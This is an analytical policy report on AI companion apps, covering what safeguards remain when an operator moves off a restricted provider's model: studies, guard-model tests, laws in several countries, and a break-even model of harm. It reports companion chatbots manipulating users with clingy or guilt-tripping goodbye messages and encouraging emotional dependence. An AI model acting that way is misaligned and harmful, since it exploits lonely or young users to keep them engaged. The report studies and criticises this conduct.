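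In one study, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika tended to ask questions. When people expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to respond with advice. Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users had created so many different characters. The study doesn't rate either style as safer, and it can't show how switching models would affect users because the people and settings differed as well as the models.

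Chu and colleagues found that a provider's model changes its behavior over the course of a relationship. Each week, GPT-4.1 became about eight percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question when someone expressed inner distress. It also became more likely to set limits or refer the person to outside help. A referral may be the right response, but a single test in the first week would have missed the change.

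### Harms that move with the app

Some manipulative tactics work the same way on any model. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative.

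The rates of clingy goodbyes were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time. Chai's low rate is surprising because the company had trained a model to choose replies that kept users talking. Training for engagement evidently doesn't always produce clingy goodbyes, though Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the test.

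The researchers tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 participants, who talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each participant received one of six prewritten replies. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing first, they sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. In people's answers afterwards, the extra messages were associated with curiosity and anger, but not with enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

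Every group talked to the same OpenAI model, so the difference came from the wording of one reply. An operator can add that reply with ordinary software, whichever model the app uses. If the app already does this, leaving OpenAI won't change the reply a user gets when trying to go to bed.

The same applies to the tactics that Rauh and colleagues recorded in the menus and screens of five apps. When a user closed a chat, HiWaifu suggested similar characters to talk to. Linky had slot-machine games and showed users unprompted messages from strangers, who could have been people or AI characters. These features can all be built without a language model.

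### Small operators

Some small companion companies have practices that would be a concern on any model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers in 2026. One of them, Noé Campo, the developer of Seewa AI, could read every conversation on his site, although it told users that their chats were encrypted and would stay private. About a third of the photos that users had uploaded were tagged "intimate". He had also built a system that sends people who haven't replied for several days an email based on their last conversation. His sample message was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

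Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, could also read his users' chats, and called some of them disturbing. He let users connect their own models, including open-weight ones without their original safety training. The operator then no longer chooses the model, so the app has no single rate of unsafe responses. Two people could talk to the same character, one using a model that refuses to discuss methods of self-harm and the other using a model that doesn't refuse.

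Luong thought his users tended to be young, but he collected no data on their ages. Dennis Colley said the core users of his site, HereHaven, were roughly 16 to 25. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found that many asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI with his wife, said stronger age checks would drive users away. The couple read flagged messages themselves, so moderation there depends on whether they have the time and can bear to read them.

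The article doesn't report that any of these developers had left a restricted provider, so it isn't evidence of what migration does. It is more useful for showing who is left to protect users when an operator of this size runs its own model. A provider can suspend an operator that ignores its rules on children, but it can do much less about a false promise of encryption on the app's website, which it may never read.

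### When the provider stops watching

An operator that moves all its traffic to a replacement model loses the original provider's classifiers, monitoring and audits. A company that hosts the new model may do some of this work, but an operator that runs the model on its own machines has to do its own checks.

The protection users lose depends on how closely the provider was monitoring the app. Some small erotic apps on ChatGPT were evading OpenAI's enforcement in 2023, so their users probably lost little if the apps left. Teenagers using an app that the provider had audited would lose more, as would users in danger if the provider's classifiers caught replies that the app's own software missed.

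The operator can install its own filters. Several developers publish guard models, which read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe, but *CompanionSafe* found that they are bad at spotting the harms particular to companions. It scored each guard model from 0 to 100, based on how many harmful replies the model caught and how often the replies it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard 3, a free model from Meta, scored zero on disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, even when the researchers gave it definitions of all four. The best general guard model in the test also scored zero on disregard and manipulation, and scored 23 on control and 12 on infidelity.

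The researchers then trained Llama Guard 3 on failures from their own test to make CompanionGuard. It scored 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard. Training took about half an hour on eight GPUs, which would cost around $10 at the rent assumed in the earlier example, but somebody first had to generate and label 17,000 examples. CompanionGuard also wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples, and blocking all of those would soon annoy an operator's users.

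CompanionGuard was also much less impressive on other people's data. It correctly labelled 73.5% of 1,391 real companion dialogues as safe or unsafe. About 70% of the dialogues were safe, so a filter that approved everything would have done almost as well. It did improve more on a second set of real conversations.

An operator can therefore replace much of what a provider does about hate speech or explicit instructions, if it chooses to. It would struggle to build a reliable check on manipulation, but it may not have had one before, because the providers' policies cover little beyond content. The user certainly loses a second company that could have stepped in.

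Users do gain some privacy if the operator runs the model itself, because the woman's account of her day no longer goes to OpenAI or Anthropic. Privacy mattered to some of AI Dungeon's players, who objected to strangers reading their stories. But her conversations still aren't private, since the operator may read them, as Campo and Luong did.

### Could the better model be the riskier one?

These tests all measure how often a model gives bad replies, and a frontier model might give fewer of them while making people more attached. A captain who remembers the woman's sister, notices when she is sad and never repeats a joke is better company than one who confuses her sister with her boss. She may talk to him every evening for a year and see less of her friends, even though a judge who read every conversation might find nothing to flag. If the operator moved to a less capable model, she might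 lose interest.

This is a serious objection to treating a low unsafe rate as proof of safety, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the studies above compares how attached people become to a stronger and a weaker model playing the same character. The closest result is an exploratory comparison by Chu and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 gave people with a strong bond to their companion more warmth and less advice than it gave others when they asked for help. These people already felt close to a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that a more capable model made them feel that way.

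*CAREBench* gives another reason not to assume that frontier models handle attachment well. All seven models, including Claude Fable 5, gave unacceptable answers to three of its prompts, though Claude Fable 5 failed on only 2.3% of prompts overall. One of the three was about emotional dependence and discouraging outside help, and another was about grief after a model update.

But people became attached to companions long before today's models existed. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. Meta also made its characters more engaging while its model got worse at maths, so an operator may be able to train a weaker model to hold people's attention. The replacement could then be as hard to leave as the frontier model and respond worse when a user is in crisis.

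An operator could test this by randomly giving new users one of two models with the same character card, filters and notifications. The operator would have to follow the users for several months and ask about loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people, as well as count unsafe replies. Chai and Meta have run randomised tests of this kind on their users, but the results they published were about how much people used the app.

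## Which rules still bind an app after it leaves?

When an operator moves its app to an open-weight model, its old provider's usage policy no longer covers that traffic. But a growing number of places have new laws on companion chatbots that protect children and people in a suicidal crisis, and these laws bind whoever offers the app, whichever model it runs on. For those groups in those places, the argument's fourth premise, that nothing comparable replaces the provider's policy, is wrong. The premise is closer to the truth for other adults. App stores and payment firms still restrict erotica, but few laws deal with apps that make lonely adults more attached than is good for them.

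### Open-weight licences

Meta releases its Llama models under a licence that includes an acceptable use policy. The Llama 3 versions of the policy forbid exploiting children, promoting suicide or self-harm, passing off the model's output as human, practising medicine or another regulated profession without a licence, and omitting legally required age checks. They don't forbid romance, erotic fiction for adults or encouraging emotional dependence, so an operator that leaves Claude to sell erotic role-play can generally sell it on Llama without breaching Meta's terms.

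Meta can end the licence of an operator that breaks the policy, and the operator must then delete the model. But Meta can't see conversations on someone else's machines, so it would have to learn of the breach some other way, and sue if the operator ignored the termination. In 2024, reporters found sexual role-play involving children on Chub, a service built on Llama 2, which gave Meta an obvious reason to act. Meta isn't known to have acted against Chub's licence or any other companion operator's.

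Many newer models have no such policy. Qwen3-32B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek-V3.2 under the MIT licence. Both licences mainly require the operator to keep the copyright and licence notices, and neither restricts what the model may be used for. DeepSeek's original licence for V3, from December 2024, prohibited some uses, including exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups in ways likely to cause harm. DeepSeek dropped these restrictions when it moved V3 to the MIT licence in March 2025.

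An operator that doesn't like Llama's licence terms can pick a model with fewer restrictions, so the licence is the weakest of the rules that still bind the app.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

A company that hosts an open-weight model can set its own terms and, unlike Meta, handles the traffic. Chai told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that it relied on an outside partner to host one of its proprietary models and provide the safety mechanisms. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the partner checked what users typed but not what the model replied. Those checks might catch a user who asks for something illegal, but they would miss a chatbot character that encourages self-harm unprompted.

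An intermediary such as OpenRouter expects its customers to follow the terms of the model they choose, which adds few restrictions if the model has a permissive licence. The rules of cloud companies that rent out plain servers mostly cover illegal or dangerous uses. Amazon's cloud policy, for example, prohibits child sexual exploitation and the promotion of violence but has no general ban on erotica. Amazon cut off the social network Parler entirely in January 2021, but there is no well-known case of a cloud company doing this to a companion app.

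App stores are stricter about sex. Apple's review guidelines ban explicit sexual descriptions intended to arouse, and Google Play's policy on AI-generated content bans apps primarily intended to be sexually gratifying. Google also requires apps to let users report offensive output from within the app. Enforcement looks inconsistent. Rauh and colleagues studied five companion apps from Google Play and found that erotica was prevalent. Linky's opening screen showed character descriptions that suggested incest.

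The stores' age ratings didn't keep children out either. All four services that eSafety questioned relied on the ratings, on self-declared ages, or on both. Apple's age check worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. In February 2026 Apple announced stricter checks for adult-rated apps in Australia, shortly before most of the country's new set of codes took effect.

An operator can avoid the app stores by running a website, as Chub does, but it still has to collect money. Stripe, a large payment processor, prohibits pornography, including written material, so an operator that left an AI provider over its ban on erotica may face a similar ban from its payment processor. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai lost its card processor over explicit content, even though it had just tightened its rules. Specialist processors accept adult businesses, usually for higher fees. None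 of these companies is likely to refuse an app that encourages dependence but has no explicit content.

### California

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The definition doesn't mention who built the model or where it runs, so switching models doesn't change whether a company counts as an operator.

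The operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It may not let the companion talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and publishes that protocol on its website. If a user tells the companion that they want to die, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many such referrals they made.

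A user who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen notes that plaintiffs don't have to prove financial loss and that repeated conversations could multiply the damages.

SB 243 also has rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but they apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which is less likely if it never asks. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces these rules with far more detailed ones. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

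Under the new law, operators can't avoid the rules for children by not asking. As the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out, they must either determine each user's age, using data from the operating system or app store where possible, or give everyone the protections meant for children. For an operator that admits children, these include default settings that only a parent can change:

- The companion doesn't carry memories over from earlier conversations, with some leeway for users of 16 and 17.
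- Push notifications are off.
- A session lasts at most one hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

Provider policies barely cover any of these. The law also requires reasonable measures to prevent the companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. If the woman were 15, the captain's message about sitting alone in the dark until she returned would be a problem under several of these rules.

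Changing models can itself create duties. An operator that admits children must carry out a risk assessment before releasing a "substantial modification", an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Replacing the model behind the captain would usually qualify. The operator would then have to document how it evaluated the risks to children and reduce the ones it found. No provider is known to ask this much of a departing customer.

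Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 2,000 children in California, it could owe $10 million. Children who suffer actual harm, and their parents, can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress.

The law has two weaknesses. Independent audits don't start until 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from them until 2032. That exemption probably covers every company that makes only companion apps.

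The dates also leave a gap. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, with no later start date for that change. On a plain reading, the three-hourly reminder therefore ends in January and its replacement arrives six months later. The disclosure rule and the suicide protocol stay in force throughout because they protect users of any age.

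### New York

New York's first companion law, known as Article 47, has applied since November 2025. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. They must also tell users they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

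The statute defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these criteria with "and", an operator could argue that its captain character isn't covered because he asks about a user's feelings only when she brings them up.

Article 48 has a much wider definition but protects only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that it covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. With a minor, the system may not suggest a personal relationship, make emotional appeals, present opinions as its own or flatter. It also may not use personal information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.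 Companion apps depend on most of these behaviors, so the law comes close to banning them for minors.

Operators must use a reasonable method to establish users' ages and can't rely on users' own claims to be adults. The law counts someone as a covered minor only if the operator actually knows they are under 18, which could protect an operator if a teenager gets past a reasonable age check.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can have unlawfully obtained data destroyed, along with the algorithms trained on it. Destruction is a greater threat to operators with their own models than to those that rent. An operator that migrated to a model fine-tuned on chats it illegally collected from minors could lose that model.

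Some of the terms in New York's law are vague. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the law doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

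Courts could also strike down the rules. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that trade groups have sued California and other states over online safety laws on free-speech grounds. A ban on opinions and flattery is probably more vulnerable to such a challenge than a limit on notifications, because it more directly regulates what a chatbot expresses. For now, the number of laws is growing. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions similar laws in Georgia, Oregon and Washington.

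### Outside the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users can encounter content from other users, including apps that let people publish characters for others to chat with. It also requires strong age checks from services that publish pornography, unless the pornography is only text. An app may fall outside both parts if the company creates all the characters itself and they exchange only text with users. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

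The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Anthropic's policy has similar wording, but the Act's ban applies only where the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A single guilt-tripping goodnight message would rarely meet that test, though months of them might. Since August 2026 the Act has also required that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover these rules, so an app can't avoid them by using an open model.

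China's rules on human-like interaction services, in effect since 15 July 2026, go furthest in regulating app design. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 told companies not to design services to induce dependence or replace social contact. Companies would have to remind users to take note of their time after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user said they intended to kill themselves. Emotional companionship services would also have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. These rules protect adults as well as children.

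Australia regulates companion apps through industry codes and standards, which cover unlawful material and material unsuitable for children. The last of the codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. These codes require age checks so that only adults can use the features most likely to generate material such as pornography.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Highest penalties | Enforcement against companion apps |
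|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform in the state | AI disclosure, suicide protocol, yearly reports from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, in private suits | No known judgment |
| California SB 1119 | The same operators; most duties apply only if they admit children | Age checks, risk assessments, limits on memory, notifications, time and manipulative replies | $15,000 per affected child, plus private damages | Most duties start in July 2027 |
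| New York Article 47 | Apps that simulate a lasting relationship | Repeated AI notice, suicide protocol | $15,000 a day | No known case |
| New York Article 48 | Most conversational AI, for users known to be minors | Age checks, ban on companion features | $25,000 per violation; destruction of data and algorithms | Starts in January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services with content shared between users; pornography services | Action on illegal content, child protection, age checks | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Investigation of Novi, maker of the companion site Joi, over age checks, from early 2026 |
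| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Ban on harmful manipulation, AI disclosure | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for manipulation, whichever is higher for large firms | No known case |
| China's rules on human-like services | Public services that simulate a personality and emotional interaction | In the draft: limits on dependence, two-hour reminders, easy exit, human help in a crisis | In the draft: orders to correct, suspension of the service | No known case |
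| Australian codes and standards | Online services, including AI companions | Age checks on high-risk features, moderation, testing, reporting tools | A$49.5 million per breach | Demands for information from four services; no penalty reported |

### Apps that run their own models

Most of these laws are too new to have an enforcement record. But regulators have already acted against operators that weren't simply renting a frontier model, mostly under older or more general rules.

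Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. It found that the app had no real age check and didn't block people even when they said they were children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for using people's data without a valid legal basis and for inadequate age checks. It also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model. A privacy regulator has more to examine when a company trains on its users' chats than when it rents a model.

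In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal notices to Chai, Character.AI, Chub and Nomi, asking about their practices from July to September. All four used several models, including some they had trained or fine-tuned themselves or that others had fine-tuned and shared.

| Service | Share of its models, by type | Trust and safety staff | Changes in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
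| Chai | 44% proprietary, 22% commercial, 33% commercial and fine-tuned | 6.5 | Ended free access in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | 33% proprietary, 52% commercial and fine-tuned, 15% fine-tuned by the community | 37 | Introduced age checks and closed chat to under-18s |
| Chub | All fine-tuned by the community, over half of them also by Chub | 0 | Withdrew |
| Nomi | 17% proprietary, 67% commercial, 17% fine-tuned by the community | 0 of 7 employees | Made or planned changes to age checks and detection of harmful material |

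These are shares of models, so they don't show which models handled most of the conversations. The label "commercial" also doesn't show whether a model was open-weight or rented.

None of the companies had a robust age check. Chub used no tools to check its models' output and no filters for self-harm in users' input. Nomi didn't check its main proprietary model's replies for pornography, while Character.AI used classifiers on the output of all its text, image and video models. All these companies controlled at least some of their models, yet their safeguards varied greatly, as one would expect if the operator's effort matters more than who owns the weights. eSafety holds that a company using somebody else's model is still responsible for filtering its inputs and outputs.

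eSafety relied on the companies' answers and didn't test the apps. On one point its report is hard to reconcile with itself. It lists Chai among the services that didn't direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, but Chai said that it passed such messages to a separate model that provided "resources and de-escalation".

The notices didn't allege a breach, and eSafety reported no fines. Chub had already withdrawn from Australia, and the other three services still made or planned improvements. Chai ended free access the day before the new codes took effect, which suggests that the law was the reason. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States, so pressure from the Australian regulator probably wasn't the only reason for its changes.

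Lawsuits may have had the largest effect. Character.AI was still known for its own models when the mother of a 14-year-old sued it in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. A company that rents its model can try to shift some of the blame to the provider.

American states are also using their general consumer-protection laws. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 recipients, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Chai, Nomi and Luka, to ask for safety tests, recall procedures and warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter was not an enforcement action, but in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under laws of this kind, which also apply to companion companies.

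### Who escapes

Foreign operators can leave a country, or appear to leave while still serving users there. Chub blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before its formal notice. Before that, Australians who searched for some characters saw this message: "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN." A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so Chub was telling users how to get around the restriction. A fine of A$49.5 million may not deter a small company with no staff or money in Australia.

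The law applies to one-person apps, but regulators can easily overlook them. An attorney general with a few lawyers will start with OpenAI or Character.AI, and may never hear of a site with a few thousand users. Small companies may also lack the staff time to carry out their legal duties. Nomi, for example, had seven employees. A provider can monitor small apps more easily than a regulator can, because its software can check every customer's messages, however small the customer is.

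The model's location matters in one situation, when someone downloads an open-weight model and writes a character card at home. There may then be no operator, since California and New York regulate those who offer a companion to somebody else. But an app such as OpenCharacter, which lets users connect their own models, still offers the companion, so it is likely to remain responsible even though it didn't choose the model.

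The largest gap in the rules concerns adults and app design. Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 instances of misleading or hidden information across their five apps, and this was only one of the types of manipulative design they looked for. HiWaifu showed a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. SB 1119 prohibits dark patterns (designs that undermine a user's choices) only for children and only in the controls that the law itself requires. It has no rule against slot-machine games or levels that reward daily use. New York prohibits driving engagement in ways that override the system's safety guardrails, but this does little to restrict an app that has hardly any guardrails.

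The woman is an adult in the United States. The app must disclose that the captain is an AI where she might mistake him for a person, and in California and New York it must refer her to help if she talks about suicide. The app may still have him tell her every night that he can't bear her leaving. General consumer-protection law might cover the worst cases, but no rule specifically covers such a message, so a regulator would have to argue that it was unfair or deceptive.

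### Which provider rules survive the move?

| Provider rule | What applies after migration |
|---|---|
| No sexual content involving children | Criminal law in many countries, plus codes such as Australia's; detection depends on the operator |
| Safeguards for minors | Stricter duties in California and New York from 2027, and in Australia now; weak elsewhere |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Similar duties in California, New York and the EU |
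| No promotion of suicide or self-harm | Crisis protocols in California and New York; Llama's licence, but not permissive ones |
| No erotica for adults | Mostly gone; some app stores and payment firms still forbid it |
| No manipulation of adults | Limited bans in the EU and China; only general law in most of the United States |
| Professional review of medical or other licensed advice | General licensing law; California bars diagnosis and treatment of children by most companions from July 2027 |
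| Monitoring and suspension by the provider | Gone, unless a host does the same |

An operator that leaves its provider to avoid rules on children gains little in places with new laws, and by July 2027 it will face tighter limits there than the provider imposed. An operator that leaves to sell erotica to adults escapes a binding rule, though it still needs a way to take payment. Leaving also mostly frees operators from the rule against manipulating adults, but providers had hardly enforced that rule on companion apps.

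Losing the provider's monitoring affects all the other rows. A provider can notice a dangerous reply within seconds and suspend an app within days, while eSafety published its findings months after the period it had asked about.

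## When does a restriction reduce harm although apps can leave?

A restriction can reduce total harm even if many apps leave, because the apps that stay become safer. It increases total harm only if the replacement models do more harm than the provider's model did before the restriction, and enough use moves to them. The share that has to move can be large. In the example below, total harm increases only if more than 60% of all use moves.

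### The break-even share

Start with all the hours that people would spend in companion apps on one provider's model if the provider imposed no restriction. Imagine that somebody could score the harm done in those hours, counting a death as far worse than a hurtful remark. Four quantities then decide the outcome:

- a is the harm per hour on the provider's model without the restriction.
- r is the harm per hour on the same model with the restriction.
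- x is the harm per hour on the replacement model.
- m is the share of use that migrates.

If people keep using the apps for the same number of hours, a share of 1 − m stays at r and a share of m moves to x. The restriction reduces harm when the new average is below the old one:

(1 − m)r + mx < a

This is the same as r + m(x − r) < a. If x is greater than r, dividing by x − r gives

m < (a − r) / (x − r)

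The right-hand side is the break-even share. If x is no greater than r, and r is below a, the restriction reduces harm no matter how many apps leave.

With the invented values a = 10, r = 4 and x = 14, the break-even share is (10 − 4) / (14 − 4), or 60%. If 60 of 100 hours migrate, each becomes 4 points more harmful than it would have been without the restriction, which adds 240 points. The 40 hours that stay each become 6 points less harmful, which removes 240.

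If x equals a, the hours that migrate are exactly as harmful as they would have been without the restriction. Every hour that stays is less harmful, so the restriction helps unless all the hours migrate. The restriction can backfire only when x exceeds a, because an average of r and x can't be higher than both.

| Harm per hour on the replacement (x), with a = 10 and r = 4 | Break-even share | Average harm if half of use migrates |
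|---|---|---|
| 7 | None; the restriction always helps | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 7 |
| 14 | 60% | 9 |
| 22 | 33% | 13 |

### When people use the apps less

Now suppose that some people stop, so that 10% of the original use ends, a share m migrates and the rest stays on the restricted model. The average over the original hours is then (0.9 − m) × 4 + 14m, which is below 10 when m is below 64%. The threshold barely changes because the hours that ended would otherwise have been spent on the restricted model, where use does little harm.

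Suppose instead that nobody quits the apps that stay, but use of the apps that leave falls by a fifth, perhaps because the captain is duller. Each migrated hour becomes 0.8 hours at 14 points, or 11.2 points. The break-even share rises to 6 / (11.2 − 4), about 83%. If use of the departing apps fell by more than about 29%, the restriction would reduce harm even if every app left.

Both calculations assign zero harm to an hour of app use that ends. This understates the harm if the woman deletes her app and spends the same evening on a worse one. The test also ignores benefits, so it leaves out any real comfort she loses when that hour ends.

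### Which apps leave

Averages can hide large differences between apps. Suppose a, r and x stay the same, but 80 of the 100 hours are spent in mild apps, which cause 5 points of harm per hour, and 20 in risky apps, which cause 30. For both kinds, the restriction cuts harm by 60% and the replacement model raises it by 40%.

If only the risky apps leave, their users suffer 12 extra points of harm in each of 20 hours, while the restriction spares users of the mild apps 3 points in each of 80 hours. Both amounts come to 240 points, so total harm stays the same even though only 20% of use has migrated. If only the mild apps leave, total harm falls by 200 points even though 80% of use has migrated.

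To tell whether its restriction works, a provider therefore needs to know what kind of apps left as well as the overall migration rate. Even when total harm falls, some people can end up worse off. With the original numbers and 30% migration, average harm drops from 10 to 7, but it rises from 10 to 14 for users of the apps that left. If those users are mostly teenagers, a provider might reasonably object to the restriction even though it lowers total harm.

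### Apps that never join

The share of use that a restriction pushes away, m, is measured against what would have happened without the restriction, so it has to include new apps that would have used the provider's model but start elsewhere because of its rules. Suppose existing apps account for 100 hours of use, of which 10 migrate. New apps would have added another 50 hours on the provider's model, but 40 of those are on open-weight models instead. Then m is 50 out of 150, or 33%, whereas counting only departures would give 10%.

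An app such as Chub belongs in this count only if it would otherwise have chosen the restricted provider, which is hard to establish.

### What a delay is worth

Apps leave at different times. If they leave at a constant rate and take a year on average, the share m that has left after t years is 1 − e^(−t). With the original numbers, the restriction reduces harm at any moment by 6 − 10m, or 10e^(−t) − 4. This reduction falls to zero after about 11 months, when 60% of use has left.

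By then the restriction has prevented a good deal of harm. The harm prevented minus the harm added over T years is 10(1 − e^(−T)) − 4T, which stays positive until T is about 2.2. So even if every app eventually leaves for a more harmful model, for about the first 27 months the restriction has prevented more harm than it has added. If the replacement models improve to below 10 points in the meantime, the later losses never happen. This is quite possible, since the open-weight models from 2026 had much lower unsafe rates than those from 2025.

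However, the delay may be short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Companion apps don't need the most capable model, so most of the delay comes from the work of switching.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses the same constant-rate assumption to study whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that both attackers and defenders could use. Withholding the model delays only those who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the delay hurts defenders more.

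This reasoning only partly applies to companion apps. In Commey's model, a restriction hurts slow defenders, because they go without a useful tool. A companion app operator that is slow to replace Claude keeps its users on the restricted model, as the provider intended. But it still matters which operators are slow, because if those that care least about safety leave quickest, the restriction will soon cover mainly the apps that needed it least.

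### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured all four quantities for companion apps, and the closest measurements use different units.

| Quantity | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| a | None by outsiders | Tests of the provider's model with the restriction switched off |
| r and x | Unsafe rates in simulated conversations | How often risky situations arise, and how much harm follows |
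| m | Shares of role-play traffic on OpenRouter | Records that follow each app from one model to another |
| Changes in use | Chai's and Meta's tests of new models on their own users | The same test when an app leaves a provider |

A provider could learn more about a and r by applying a new rule to a random half of its companion apps first, but it could no longer observe x once an app left. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that people use open-weight models without any central service, which makes it hard for researchers to track where the models spread and what effects they have.

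It is tempting to take two unsafe rates from *CompanionSafe* and insert them as r and x. To see what goes wrong, break harm per hour into three factors for each type of harm:

harm per hour = risky situations per hour × share of them that go badly × average harm when they do

At best, a benchmark measures only the middle factor. In *CompanionSafe*, every conversation was a risky situation, because GPT-4o wrote each scenario to include a request, sign of dependence or crisis signal that would bring out the behaviour being tested. In real use, one person may talk to a companion for months without mentioning suicide, while another may mention it every night.

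The missing factors can matter because there are many types of harm and models have different weaknesses. If there were only one type, the factors might be the same for a, r and x. They would then cancel out, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves the break-even share unchanged. But MiMo V2.6 Pro, for example, has a higher overall unsafe rate than GPT-5.6 Luna and a lower rate for infidelity (17% against 27%), so someone who cared mainly about infidelity would prefer MiMo as the replacement.

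The missing factors may also differ between models. People may confide more in a companion that listens well, so risky situations could come up more often per hour with a better model.

For *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) collected 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit and labelled them for harms such as control, manipulation and self-harm. These conversations are useful for testing whether software can recognise a harmful reply. They can't show how common harmful replies are, because people tend to post conversations that shocked or amused them, and there is no record of how many hours of ordinary conversation went unposted.

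### Does crime move elsewhere?

Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar objection, that if a city makes robbery harder on one street, robbers will just move to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for example by tightening security at cash machines.

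Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covers more than 570 separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type:

| Type of displacement | Checks | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
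| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The last column counts cases in which crime also fell where the measure didn't apply, such as in neighbouring streets. The reviewers could compare the size of the effects in 13 of the studies. When crime moved to another place, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction from the measure.

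The 26% figure is the share of checks that found displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime moved, so using it as m would be a mistake. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the figures as a general guide. The true extent of displacement may be higher, because offenders can move to places or crimes for which researchers have no data.

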